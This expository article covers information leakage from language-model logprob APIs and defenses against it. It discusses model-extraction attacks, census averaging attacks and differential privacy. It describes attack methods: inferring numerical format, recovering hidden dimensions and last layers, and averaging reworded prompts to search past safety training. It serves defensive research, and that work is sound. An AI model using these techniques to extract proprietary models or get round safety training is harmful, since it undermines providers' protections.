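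The full method searches for the constant. If the logits are in BF16, the first token's logit has only 65,536 possible values, and each implies a different constant. The researchers add each candidate constant to the other 19 logprobs and keep it only if all the results are valid BF16 values, allowing for tiny rounding errors. If any candidate survives, the logits were probably in BF16. They repeat the test for other formats, starting with the coarsest. If no format fits, they conclude that the logits have 32 bits. The calculation takes milliseconds.

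Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. When they tested the method on an open model whose format they controlled, its main weakness was telling apart two 8-bit formats, one of which it misidentified 11% of the time. The results also apply only to the logits, since a model could store its weights or do its earlier calculations in another format.

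The leak exists because the API prints more digits than the model's logits contain. A BF16 logit between 16 and 32 is always a multiple of 0.125, so two such logits can't differ by 0.01. If the API reports their logprobs to six decimal places, the user learns almost nothing more about which token is more likely, but can see that the values lie on a grid.

The number of digits a provider must remove depends on the size of the logits. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 lie on a grid with steps of 0.125. Rounding to two decimal places adds an error of at most 0.005, so the grid would still be easy to see. Rounding to one decimal place would blur it in a single answer, though someone who compared many answers might still detect it. For logits between 4 and 8, the steps are about 0.03, and rounding to one decimal place should hide them.

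A model's numerical format is a minor secret, and customers have a legitimate interest in knowing it. A provider can save money by switching to a less precise format, which may make the model slightly worse, and this test could reveal an unannounced switch. One decimal place is enough for most uses of logprobs, but an auditor checking for a change in format needs more.

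## Adding noise, and whether repeated queries remove it

A provider can add random error to each logprob before reporting it. If the error changes each time, a user can repeat the query and average the answers until little error remains. Statistical agencies responded by adding the same error whenever a query was repeated, but researchers then found different queries with the same true answer, so the errors could still be averaged out. Language models are also vulnerable to this, and their low-rank structure creates another weakness.

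### Averaging out independent noise

Suppose an API adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every logprob. The true logprob of No in the running example is −1.171, and three answers to the same question might give −0.8, −1.9 and −1.3. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so the average of n answers has a standard deviation of

0.5 / √n

The error is 0.05 with 100 answers and 0.005 with 10,000. A single answer would typically give a probability of No between 0.19 and 0.51, while the average of 100 would give one between 0.29 and 0.33.

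Adding more noise is a poor remedy. Doubling the noise forces an attacker to make four times as many queries, but it also doubles the error for an honest user who asks once.

Counts are even easier to recover because they are whole numbers, so rounding an average that is within half a unit of the true count gives the exact count. The blog post *Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder* gives an example with a true count of 19 and noise of at most 5 in either direction. After 100 requests, the average was 19.07.

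### How record keys fix the noise

The cell key method prevents this by making the noise depend on who is in a cell. Marley and Leaver (2011), in *A Method for Confidentialising User-Defined Tables*, describe the version that the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) built for TableBuilder, a website it released in August 2009 that lets people design their own census tables. In Meindl's version, the method has three steps:

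1. The office permanently assigns each person's record a random number between 0 and 1, called the record key.
2. When a user requests a cell, the software adds up the record keys of everyone in it and keeps only the part after the decimal point. This is the cell key.
3. The software looks up the true count and the cell key in a fixed table, which gives the noise to add.

In the village from the first section, suppose the four teachers with a disability have record keys of 0.31, 0.87, 0.45 and 0.62. These add up to 2.25, so the cell key is 0.25. The doctor is alone in a cell, so the cell key is simply the doctor's own record key, say 0.73. For a true count of 1, Meindl's example table gives the following noise:

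| Cell key | Noise | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5165 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5165 to 0.9674 | +1 | 2 |
| 0.9674 to 0.9996 | +2 | 3 |
| 0.9996 to 1 | +3 | 4 |

The office would publish a count of 2 for both the doctor's cell and the total number of doctors, because both cells contain the same person. Repeating the query or describing the same group in other words gives no new information. The software doesn't have to store earlier requests, because it can recalculate the noise from the keys.

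The drawback is that tables no longer add up, because a total has a different cell key from its parts. In one of Meindl's examples, the published savings of men and women add up to 137,308,100.5, but the published total is 137,308,234.1. Meindl says this is a key reason statistical offices hesitate to adopt the method. The ABS used to adjust its tables further so that they added up. It stopped doing this for the 2016 census because it gave similar items slightly different values in different tables, according to its user guide, *Census of Population and Housing*.

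A model provider can avoid the problem by adding the noise to the logits before applying softmax, so that the noisy probabilities still add up to 1.

### Different queries with the same true total

The cell key method adds the same noise to two cells only when they contain exactly the same people. Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, avoided the repeated noise by using different groups of people whose counts add up to the same total.

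Suppose an attacker wants to know how many men live in a suburb, and TableBuilder sorts them into seven age groups from 10–19 to 70–79. The attacker requests the number aged 10 to 59 and the number aged 60 to 79, and adds them, then does the same for 10 to 49 and 50 to 79. Both sums have the same true value, but the four groups contain different people, so each count has its own noise. Averaging the sums from many such splits removes most of the noise.

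Seven age groups allow 63 splits. Each group can go on either side, which makes 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Half of these are mirror images of the other half, which leaves 64, and one of those puts everybody on the same side. In general, m categories allow

2^(m−1) − 1

splits, so each extra category roughly doubles the number.

If the noise on each count is a whole number from −5 to 5, all equally likely, then the noise in one sum has a standard deviation of about 4.5. Averaging 63 sums reduces this to 0.56, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the correct total about 63% of the time. Two more age groups would allow 255 splits and raise this to about 93%. (The attacker has to discard any split in which one side comes back as zero, because TableBuilder replaced very small counts with zeros.)

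The attack can also recover those hidden small counts. In the invented example in *Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder*, the suburb has 301 men, 3 of them in their seventies. The attacker estimates the total with and without that age group, gets 301 and 298, and subtracts to get 3.

For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on a synthetic dataset instead of the real census. They queried the ABS algorithm through a test interface, using 107 categories and noise of at most 2. With 200 splits per category, they recovered all 107 counts, including six that the software had suppressed. They also tested the attack on the ages in an extract from the 1994 US census. With noise of at most 5 and 250 splits per age, they recovered 93% of the counts.

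The ABS kept the maximum noise secret, but a user can find that too. The user asks for the number of men, the number of women and the total in some category, then subtracts the total from the sum of the other two. The true counts cancel, leaving a combination of three noise values that can be at most three times the maximum. If the maximum is 5, repeating this for 200 categories reveals it with a probability of about 95%.

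Asghar and Kaafar show that noise of fixed size eventually averages out over repeated queries, whatever its distribution. They also show that to prevent this, the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of queries.

### The agency's position

The ABS disputed the practical risk, calling the researchers' claims "incorrect and alarmist" in *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (ABS, 2019). It said nobody could reconstruct the whole census database through TableBuilder because the tool didn't contain the whole database. It also cited its strict registration process and monitoring of site use. The ABS said in an April letter, *ABS response to TableBuilder article* (ABS, 2019), that it had taken measures to address the "theoretical vulnerability" and had not told the researchers about all its protections. iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified*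 reported that the ABS considered the problem fixed.

Asghar and Kaafar say the ABS told them it planned to limit each user's queries, give guests less detailed data, and monitor usage logs. These changes make the attack harder to carry out but don't change how the noise works. The researchers doubted that anyone could choose a safe query limit, since 100 queries were enough to remove noise of at most 2 from most counts.

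*ABS Perturbation Methodology Through the Lens of Differential Privacy*, by the ABS statisticians Bailie and Chien, estimates that an attacker would have at most a 0.4% chance of working out a cell with a true count of 1. But that estimate is for a different attack, which succeeds only if the noise in a table happens to leave one possible set of true counts. For example, if the noise is at most 1 and the office publishes 3 men, 5 women and 11 people in total, the only true counts that add up are 4, 6 and 10. This attack doesn't average over many splits, so its low success rate is little evidence that an attack that does would also rarely succeed.

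The ABS had a reasonable case that registration and monitoring would stop many attackers, but Asghar and Kaafar were right that the noise alone would not. The ABS's letter stressed that TableBuilder is not an API, so people use it through a website instead of connecting their own programs to it. Asghar and Kaafar point out that an attacker could still write a script to query the website. Model providers are in a weaker position because a model API is designed for such scripts, and many of its legitimate customers send millions of requests.

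### Tying the noise to the prompt

Boyle and colleagues adapted repeatable noise to language models. They wanted to conceal the hidden dimension from a user who can see every token's logit, which is much more access than current APIs give.

The simplest form of repeatable noise would be a fixed list, with one value for each token, added to the logits for every prompt. This fails because a user can cancel it by subtraction. The table shows what happens when the toy model from the third section adds a fixed list of noise to its logits for prompts A and C:

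| Token | Fixed noise | Prompt A with noise | Prompt C with noise | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 |
| No | −0.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Maybe | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 | −4 |
| Unsure | 0.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 | −6 |
| Never | −0.3 | −2.3 | −10.3 | −8 |

The last column is exactly what it would be without noise. An attacker who subtracts one prompt's logits from those of all the others gets noise-free data with the same low rank as before.

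The noise therefore has to vary between prompts. Some watermarking methods mark a model's text by slightly favoring certain tokens, which they choose based on the last few words. Boyle and colleagues rejected choosing the noise this way because an attacker could end every prompt with the same words. All the prompts would then get the same noise, and subtraction would cancel it again.

They tied the noise to the model's hidden vector instead:

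1. The model reads the prompt and computes its hidden vector and logits as usual.
2. A cryptographic function combines the hidden vector with a secret key to produce a seed. Without the key, nobody can predict the seed.
3. The seed determines a noise value for every token.
4. The software adds this noise to the logits and picks the next token from the result.

The hidden vector serves the same purpose as the cell key. Sending the same prompt again produces the same noise, even with a different temperature or logit bias, because those settings don't affect the hidden vector. Two different prompts get unrelated noise even if they end with the same words, because their hidden vectors differ.

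Deriving the seed from the hidden vector could fail in a busy commercial service. Chauvin and colleagues found that logprobs can fluctuate even when the prompt and the model stay the same. If even the last digit of the hidden vector changes, the cryptographic function will return a completely different seed. The same prompt would then get fresh noise, which the user could average out over repeated queries. A provider could avoid this by computing the seed from the full text of the prompt, an alternative that Boyle and colleagues mention.

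The provider also has to decide whether the noise should affect the model's text. In Boyle and colleagues' design it does, which can make the answers worse. Adding noise only to the reported logprobs would not affect the answers, but the text would then be sampled from the true distribution, so a user could still estimate the 0.62 by repeating the question and counting the answers. Noise added only to the logprobs therefore mainly protects the probabilities of tokens that appear too rarely to estimate this way.

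### Which kinds of noise hid the dimension

Boyle and colleagues tested their methods on Mistral-7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. They collected the noisy logits for 10,000 prompts, each made of two random tokens, and looked for a sudden drop in the singular values. They tried two kinds of additive noise: discrete noise, which raises a random share of the logits by a fixed amount, and Gaussian noise, which adds a value from a bell curve to a random share of them.

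| Change to the logits | Result of the best attack |
|---|---|
| half of them raised by 0.1 | clear drop at 4,096 |
| half raised by 0.5 | visible bend at 4,096 |
| half raised by 1 or 2 | no sign of the dimension |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1, on a quarter or half | no sign of the dimension |
| multiplied by random factors from 1 to 11 | dimension found |
| Gaussian noise sorted to match the order of the logits | dimension found from the noise alone |
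| softplus only | clear drop at 4,096 |
| softplus, then some raised by 1 | drop near 3,600 |
| softplus, then some lowered by 1 | defense broken, but with a less distinct drop |
| softplus, then Gaussian noise | no sign of the dimension |

When noise was added, the size of each change mattered more than the share of tokens changed. Noise large enough to stop the attack also lowered the model's MMLU scores, so the researchers looked for ways to preserve the order of the tokens.

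Multiplying the logits made the model's output much worse without hiding the dimension. The factors averaged 6, so the noisy table probably still contained a strong copy of the original, with every value multiplied by 6.

Sorting the noise seemed more promising. The software draws a random value for every token, then gives the largest value to the token with the largest logit, the second largest to the next token, and so on. This keeps the tokens in order, but it also means the noise reveals that order. With 32,000 draws, the sorted values are almost the same every time, so nearly all the variation comes from which token gets which value. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the hidden dimension can be recovered from enough rankings, which explains why sorted noise revealed it even without the logits.

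Softplus is a function that also preserves order:

softplus(x) = ln(1 + exp(x))

Boyle and colleagues multiplied each prompt's logits by a random factor between 1 and 4, applied softplus and then added noise. Softplus leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones toward zero. It spreads out the top logits relative to the rest, so the noise is less likely to change their order.

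Softplus doesn't protect anything by itself, because an attacker can reverse it with x = ln(exp(y) − 1). The random factor only scales each prompt's logits, which leaves the rank unchanged. If the software then subtracts a fixed amount from some logits, an attacker can detect this from negative values, since softplus outputs are always positive. The most negative value shows roughly how much was subtracted, so the attacker can add that amount back to the values that are zero or below and then reverse the softplus. When the software instead added a fixed amount to some logits, the attackers shifted each prompt's values to a common average before reversing the softplus, and got an estimate about 12% too low.

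Gaussian noise leaves no constant amount for an attacker to find. Softplus followed by Gaussian noise withstood every attack the researchers tried, but this combination changed the model's probabilities far more than additive noise did, so it is a poor choice for users who need the probabilities themselves.

The researchers also tried robust principal component analysis, a method that separates a low-rank table from large errors in a small share of its cells. It never succeeded where the ordinary attack failed. They repeated the additive-noise experiments on GPT-2 with 2,300 prompts, but they report softplus results only for Mistral.

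Their averaging test bears most directly on repeated queries. They raised half the logits by 2 and compared two versions of the noise. When the noise was independent, they averaged repeated answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and the defense failed at around 40 repeats. When the noise was repeatable, sending the same prompt again would have returned the same noise, so they averaged up to 50 sets of 10,000 different prompts, and the defense held.

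The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging the logits of unrelated prompts shrinks both the noise and the differences between prompts, which the attack needs to measure. The researchers suspected that this loss of signal explained the result, and left open whether the defense would fail with more data.

### Earlier tests by Carlini and colleagues

Carlini and colleagues ran a preliminary test of repeatable noise in 2024. They took the logits they had recovered from GPT-2 and OpenAI's ada and babbage, added Gaussian noise that stayed the same whenever a prompt was repeated, and extracted the last layer again. They measured how the error in the extracted layer changed with the amount of noise, comparing the result with the real weights for GPT-2 and with their own noise-free extraction for ada and babbage. They expected more noise to make extraction harder and the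 outputs less useful. They did not test whether an attacker could overcome the noise by collecting more prompts.

The Llama 7B test in the previous section showed that storing the weights at lower precision doesn't add enough noise to stop the attack, so providers can't rely on the compression they already use as a defense.

Another of their proposals uses noise to mislead the attacker about the model's size. The provider adds extra columns to the last layer and feeds them random numbers alongside the real hidden vector. The columns' weights are small enough to barely affect the output but large enough to look real. In a test on GPT-2 Small, this made the hidden dimension appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

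This trick also requires the same prompt to get the same noise every time. If the noise changed, a user could send a prompt twice and subtract one answer from the other, which would cancel the real part and leave only the effect of the fake columns. With many such pairs, the user could work out that there are 256 fake columns and subtract them from 1,024 to get the real number.

### Rewording the prompt

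An attacker can get nearly the same distribution without sending exactly the same prompt. Adding a space, a "please" or an irrelevant opening sentence will often change the probabilities only slightly, but it also changes the hidden vector, so each version gets fresh noise. This is like splitting the age groups in different ways.

Suppose that rewording the example question typically shifts the true logprob of No by 0.1 and that the repeatable noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 100 rewordings would reduce the combined variation to about 0.05, almost as low as averaging 100 answers with independent noise. The result is slightly less useful because it estimates the average over all the wordings, which may differ from the logprob for the original wording. The census attack doesn't have this problem, since its splits have exactly the same total. But seven age groups allow only 63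 splits, while a prompt has an almost unlimited number of rewordings.

The same approach weakens the protection that repeatable noise offers against someone searching for a way past safety training. In the earlier example, repeating the two requests never revealed the improvement in compliance rate from 1% to 1.05%. But the attacker could write 800 harmless opening sentences and put each one in front of both requests. The resulting 800 pairs would have fresh noise, so they should be about as informative as 800 repeats with independent noise, as long as the openings affect both requests in much the same way. The noise still slows the search, because the attacker needs 800 queries per wording instead of one.

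A provider might respond by giving similar prompts similar noise. Asghar and Kaafar describe a database tool called Diffix that does something like this. It adds several layers of noise, some determined by the individual search conditions and some by the people who match them. Repeating a query with the age groups split differently averages out the layers that change between splits, but not the layer for a condition that stays the same, such as living in a particular suburb. Other researchers later attacked Diffix by removing the layers that stay the same, then averaging over the rest.

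Layered noise would have the same problem in a language model. An attacker can subtract one prompt's output from another's to cancel the noise they share, and average over many prompts to reduce the noise that differs between them.

### Combining many different prompts

An attacker who wants the model's hidden dimension doesn't need prompts with similar answers, because the logits for all prompts vary along the same few thousand directions. The noise has no such pattern, so these directions should start to stand out with enough prompts. The calculation below estimates how many prompts are needed, using a standard statistical result for the spiked covariance model.

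Suppose a model has a vocabulary of T tokens, and its logits vary between prompts along a single direction, meaning a fixed pattern of rises and falls across the vocabulary. The movement along this direction has standard deviation s. The API adds noise with standard deviation σ to every logit, drawn independently for each token and prompt. The attacker collects the noisy logits for n prompts and looks for the direction in which they vary most.

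Noise alone will vary more in some directions than in others by chance. In the limit of large tables, the highest variance it produces is

σ² · (1 + √(T/n))²

A real direction has to be strong enough to stand out from this. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the threshold for noise with a variance of 1, and *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) derives it with the noise level written out. In the notation used here, the attacker can detect the direction if

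s² > σ² · √(T/n)

which rearranges to

n > T · (σ/s)⁴

*Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) states the same condition as a limit on the ratio of variables to samples. An example in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) has 500 variables, 1,000 samples and noise with a variance of 1, so the signal's variance has to exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. A signal with a variance of 1.5 clearly stands out, while one with a variance of 0.5 gives results that look just like pure noise.

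For Mistral-7B's 32,000 tokens, the formula gives these numbers of prompts:

| Strength of the noise | Prompts needed to detect the direction |
|---|---|
| σ = s | 32,000 |
| σ = 2s | 512,000 |
| σ = 4s | 8.2 million |
| σ = 10s | 320 million |

With repeatable noise, doubling the noise multiplies the number of prompts an attacker needs by 16, compared with four when the attacker can average repeated answers. Repeatable noise therefore provides real protection, but a determined attacker may still be able to overcome it.

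Because s measures the combined movement of all 32,000 logits, a direction can be detectable even when each logit moves very little along it. If σ is 1 and s is 0.5, a typical logit moves by only about 0.003, far less than the noise on that logit. The attacker could still detect the direction with 512,000 prompts.

Detecting a direction takes less data than measuring it accurately. One measure of accuracy is the squared overlap between the estimated and true directions, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For σ = 2s, the formula in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* gives a squared overlap of zero at 512,000 prompts, about 0.44 with twice as many, and 0.88 with ten times as many. Copying the last layer would therefore take considerably more data than counting its dimensions.

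The protection can be strong when the signal is below the threshold. *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that no method can reliably detect such a signal if its direction is completely random. But the directions in a language model are not completely random. An attacker with a related open model might already know roughly which directions to check, and could then need fewer prompts.

The calculation also suggests that Boyle and colleagues' averaging test could detect weaker directions if it kept its prompts separate. Raising a random half of the logits by 2 is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of 1, apart from a constant. With 10,000 prompts, the weakest detectable direction has an s of about 1.34. Averaging 50 unrelated sets reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't lower this threshold. Keeping all 500,000 prompts separate would lower it to about 0.50.

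A rough comparison with their other result shows how many more queries an attacker might need if the noise is repeatable. They overcame independent noise by averaging about 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 400,000 queries in all. Averaging 40 answers divides the noise by √40, which under the formula has the same effect as using 40² = 1,600 times as many prompts. The same attack on repeatable noise would then take about 16 million different prompts, or 40 times as many queries. This is a substantial increase, but it doesn't guarantee secrecy.

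These figures are calculations, not experimental results, and they rest on simplifying assumptions. The theory describes one direction, or a few, whereas Mistral-7B has 4,096, and finding the exact dimension requires detecting even the weakest of them. The theory also assumes that the noise is equally strong on every token and that variation in the logits follows a bell curve. It doesn't cover softplus, which is nonlinear, so the logits no longer have low rank. The attacker must also see all 32,000 logits for every prompt, so an API that returns 20 logprobs and ignores logit bias prevents this form of the attack without any noise.

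Boyle and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether the calculation is right. They didn't analyze more than 10,000 different prompts without averaging, try groups of reworded prompts, or measure how accurately an attacker could recover the last layer through the noise. Researchers could test the calculation directly by collecting several million noisy lists of logits from a small open model and checking, without averaging the lists, whether the hidden dimension appears at about the predicted number of prompts. They could start with a model whose hidden dimension and vocabulary are much smaller than Mistral's, since the required number of prompts falls in proportion to the vocabulary.

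## Differential privacy and limits on the number of queries

Noise of a fixed size eventually averages out, so a provider that keeps answering queries has to add more noise or stop. Differential privacy is the usual way to calculate how much noise a given number of answers needs. It suits a census office, which publishes a fixed set of tables about people, much better than it suits a model API. The API answers millions of queries, and most of what its provider wants to protect isn't information about people.

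### Rebuilding a database from noisy answers

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that enough sufficiently accurate answers to questions about a database reveal almost all of it. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains Dinur and Nissim's two attacks. In both, the database holds one secret about each of n people, such as whether the person has a disability. The attacker knows everything else about these people and can ask how many in a chosen group have a disability. Every answer is within E of the true count.

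In the first attack, the attacker asks about every possible group, then picks any list of secrets that fits all the answers. Such a list can be wrong about at most 4E people. Suppose it wrongly showed more than 2E people as having no disability. One of the queries covered exactly those people, and its true count was more than 2E. The list implies a count of 0, and no answer can be within E of both. The same argument limits mistakes in the other direction to 2E. If the error never exceeds 5% of n, the attacker gets at least 80% of the secrets right.

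This attack is impractical even for the village of 60 adults, which has about 10¹⁸ possible groups. The second attack needs only a number of queries roughly proportional to n:

1. Ask about randomly chosen groups.
2. Use linear programming to find a value between 0 and 1 for each person, so that the totals fit all the answers.
3. Round each value to 0 or 1.

This recovers most of the secrets if the errors are well below √n. In a town of 10,000 people, √n is 100, so answers within a few people of the truth would be accurate enough to expose most of the secrets.

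Larger errors can stop this attack without protecting everyone. An office could use a random half of its records to answer every query and double each result. No attacker could then reconstruct three-quarters of the secrets, but the answers might reveal everything about the people in that half.

### The guarantee for one record

Researchers proposed differential privacy in 2006, prompted by these attacks. It limits how much any one record can affect what an office publishes. A randomized method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

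Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an output that has a 10% chance of appearing without the village doctor's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. This holds even if the neighbour already knows everything about everyone else in the village.

An office can achieve this for a count by adding Laplace noise, in which larger errors are exponentially less likely. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (Bach, 2020) gives the noise's standard deviation as √2/ε, which is about 1.4 for ε = 1 and 14 for ε = 0.1. An error of 14 would be larger than the village's count of 11 adults with a disability, but it would hardly matter in a city's count.

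Noise with a fixed maximum can't satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0. If the noise never exceeds 5, an office might publish 16 when the true count is 11 but never when it is 10, so a published 16 rules out 10. *On the Connection Between the ABS Perturbation Methodology and Differential Privacy* (Sadeghi and Chien, 2024) calculates δ for noise like that in TableBuilder. With a maximum error of 11, its formula gives a δ of at least 0.00000005 when the noise has a variance of 4, and 0.0003 when it has a variance of 10. The larger variance gives a higher δ because the extreme values that can rule out a count occur more often. The paper analyzes a single count and lists combining many counts as an open challenge.

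### How the losses add up

Each answer uses up some of the total ε, which researchers call the privacy budget. By simple addition, 1,000 queries at ε = 0.1 use up 100. A more advanced bound gives a lower total in exchange for a small extra δ′. Gaikwad (2025), in *AlignDP*, states it as

total ε ≤ √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(exp(ε) − 1)

where k is the number of queries. With k = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms are 16.6 and 10.5, so the total is about 27. The advanced bound is lower because some answers happen to point toward the wrong database, which partly cancels the evidence from the others.

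Even 27 is a very weak guarantee. It allows a set of answers to be up to exp(27), or about 500 billion, times as likely with a person's record as without it. The actual leak may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one.

| Queries | Total at ε = 0.1 each, by addition | Total by the advanced bound | Typical error per count if the advanced total must stay at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
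| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 240 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 11,000 | 7,700 |

A model API uses up such a budget quickly because each token's logprobs count as a separate answer. Five 200-token replies make 1,000 answers. The provider would also need to know the most that one training record could change a logprob. One person can change the answer to a counting query by at most 1, but Bach notes that such limits are generally hard to find for other kinds of query.

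Adding more noise to each answer doesn't protect a database if the number of answers is unlimited. Bach calculates that an attacker could reconstruct a database of a million people from a few hundred million answers, even at ε = 0.024 per answer, where the typical error is about 59 people.

A census office avoids this by fixing the number of answers in advance. Bach counted the ways to work out a country's total population from the planned tables of the 2021 EU census. There were 2,775 if the office reused the same noise whenever the same group of people appeared again, and 6,378 if it drew new noise each time. An office that knows these numbers can use them to choose how much noise to add. A provider can't make the same count for every prompt users might send.

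### Training records, weights and abilities

For a language model, a record usually means a training document or everything one person contributed to the training data. Differential privacy can therefore limit membership inference, but its guarantee does not cover the model's weights or its ability to solve math problems, because neither is a record.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a useless training algorithm for logistic regression that ignores its data and sets every weight and the constant to zero. The algorithm is perfectly private, because changing the data doesn't change the model. But an attacker can still copy the model by solving equations, as with any other logistic regression. If the model has three inputs, the attacker can work out that every weight and the constant are zero from four suitable queries that all return 0.5.

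They suggested applying the definition to the weights instead, so that answers wouldn't let an attacker distinguish a model from one with slightly different weights. They left open how to do this and how large a budget it would need. Both depend largely on which models count as neighbors.

If any two models count as neighbors, the API becomes useless. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no reply could be more than 2.7 times as likely from the provider's best model as from an untrained one. If an untrained model would answer a question correctly once in 100,000 attempts, the best model could do so at most 2.7 times in 100,000.

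If only nearly identical models count as neighbors, the API can still be useful, but the definition protects only the fine detail of the weights. The limit on how well answers can distinguish two models grows with the distance between them, so it would be 1,000ε for models 1,000 small steps apart. An attacker could still make a rough copy, which may be all a competitor needs. The definition is no better at protecting abilities, which distillers can copy from ordinary correct answers.

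Differential privacy makes more sense for a small secret in a prompt. Two prompts could count as neighbors if they differ only in a four-digit PIN. In the earlier illustration, 20 lists of random numbers were together about 12,000 times as likely under the true PIN as under a wrong one. If a provider kept the total ε for all replies at 1, that ratio could not exceed about 2.7. An attacker guessing among 10,000 equally likely PINs would be right at most about 0.027% of the time, compared with 0.01% without the replies.

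But this guarantee works only when the model doesn't need the secret to reply. A bank's assistant can't report a customer's balance if its answer has to be almost the same for any balance. And if the model doesn't need the secret, the developer can leave it out of the prompt.

### Making each prediction private

A provider can protect its training records by adding noise during training. The standard method, DP-SGD, adds it to each update of the weights. The model's outputs then have the same differential privacy guarantee as its weights, so the provider could return full-vocabulary logprobs to any number of users without weakening it. Training this way is slower, uses more memory and usually makes the model less accurate.

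The alternative is to train normally and protect each answer. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) defines a prediction interface as private if its entire record of queries and answers is differentially private with respect to the training data, even when each query depends on earlier answers. It then studies the simplest case, what must be given up to protect a single prediction. A follow-up, *PAC learning with stable and private predictions* (2019), argues that protecting the whole model may be unnecessary if users see only its predictions.

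Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to GPT-2. Their method, PMixED, works as follows:

1. Divide the private text into 80 separate parts and fine-tune a copy of the model on each.
2. For each new token, select every copy with a probability of 3%, which gives 2.4 copies on average.
3. Mix each selected copy's distribution with that of the original public model, using as much of the copy as the privacy limit allows.
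4. Average the mixtures and sample one token. If no copy was selected, sample from the public model.

The mixing prevents any one part of the data from having much influence. Suppose a copy has memorized a patient's name and gives it a probability of 0.9, while the public model gives it 0.001. A mixture with 1% of the copy and 99% of the public model gives the name a probability of only about 0.01.

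The table shows perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that stood in for the private text. Lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity | Guarantee | Limit on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| public model, no fine-tuning | 38.63 | never saw the private text | none |
| PMixED | 31.95 | ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 1,024 |
| DP-SGD | about 33 | ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ | none |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 25.11 | none | none |

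PMixED achieved about half the improvement of ordinary fine-tuning. Its guarantee covers one of the 80 parts at a time, while the version of DP-SGD in this comparison covers only one training example. Even so, ε = 8 is a loose limit, since exp(8) is about 3,000. With a budget between 2 and 4, PMixED did little better than the public model.

Each prediction produces one token, so the limit of 1,024 predictions allows about five 200-token replies for all users together. Raising the limit to 8,192 increased perplexity by 1.6 and still allows only about 40 replies. Flemings and colleagues say the query budget is perhaps the method's biggest limitation. For a commercial API, unlimited answers from DP-SGD are probably worth more than this method's one-point advantage in perplexity.

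PMixED also doesn't allow the provider to return logprobs. Its privacy guarantee relies on the randomness of sampling, so it covers the sampled token but not the probabilities the token was sampled from.

One earlier method mixed the model's distribution with a uniform one, but according to Flemings and colleagues, it needed an ε of about 60 to be practical. Another, *Submix* (2022), also combined several models, but the privacy budget it used for each answer depended on the private data. It could run out of budget before answering all the planned queries, and the point at which it stopped could reveal something about that data, as a refusal can.

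### Resistance to extraction

Some providers are more concerned that a model will reproduce its training data than that an outsider can tell what was in it. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) shows that differential privacy doesn't determine whether a model will reproduce a passage. It limits how much more likely the model is to write the passage than a model that never saw it, but extraction depends on the absolute probability that the model writes it.

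Suppose a model that never saw a famous book would complete one of its lines correctly 40% of the time. Under one bound, a model trained on the book with differential privacy (ε = 1, δ = 0) could complete the line up to 64% of the time. For a random four-digit PIN in the training data, the same bound limits the model to a correct completion only 0.027% of the time. Differential privacy can therefore protect secrets that are hard to guess, but it does much less to prevent a model from reproducing predictable or widely quoted text, which may still be under copyright.

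Liu and colleagues propose a separate measure. An API is (l, b)-inextractable if every attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to make it output any protected sequence of l tokens. This minimum is about 1,000 queries for b = 10 and about 4.3 billion for b = 32.

They estimate b from the rank of each correct token, meaning its place in the model's list from most to least likely. Imagine that the next word of a protected passage is No, which ranks second in the running example. Ordinary sampling picks it 31% of the time. An attacker who restricts sampling to the top two tokens and raises the temperature can get close to 50%, but no higher, because Yes is always at least as likely. In general, a token of rank r has a probability of at most 1/r, so the probability of extracting a whole sequence in one attempt is at most

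1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l

Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would give 1/8, or b = 3. The easiest sequence in the protected text determines b for the whole API. Real attackers would usually do worse, since they don't know the correct ranks in advance.

An attacker who will accept any protected passage may need far fewer queries. With a million protected passages and b = 32, the guarantee falls from 4.3 billion queries to about 4,300.

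In tests of defenses on Llama 3.1 8B, using a collection of book texts and with b set to 32, about 20% of the passages were extractable from the original model. Instruction tuning, followed by training against word-for-word copying, reduced this to 0.4%. Limiting how many token probabilities the API returned reduced it further, to 0.03%. The second reduction is weaker evidence than the first, because it comes partly from how extraction is estimated. The estimate assumes the best possible sampling settings for tokens whose probabilities the API returns, and the model's ordinary probabilities for the rest.

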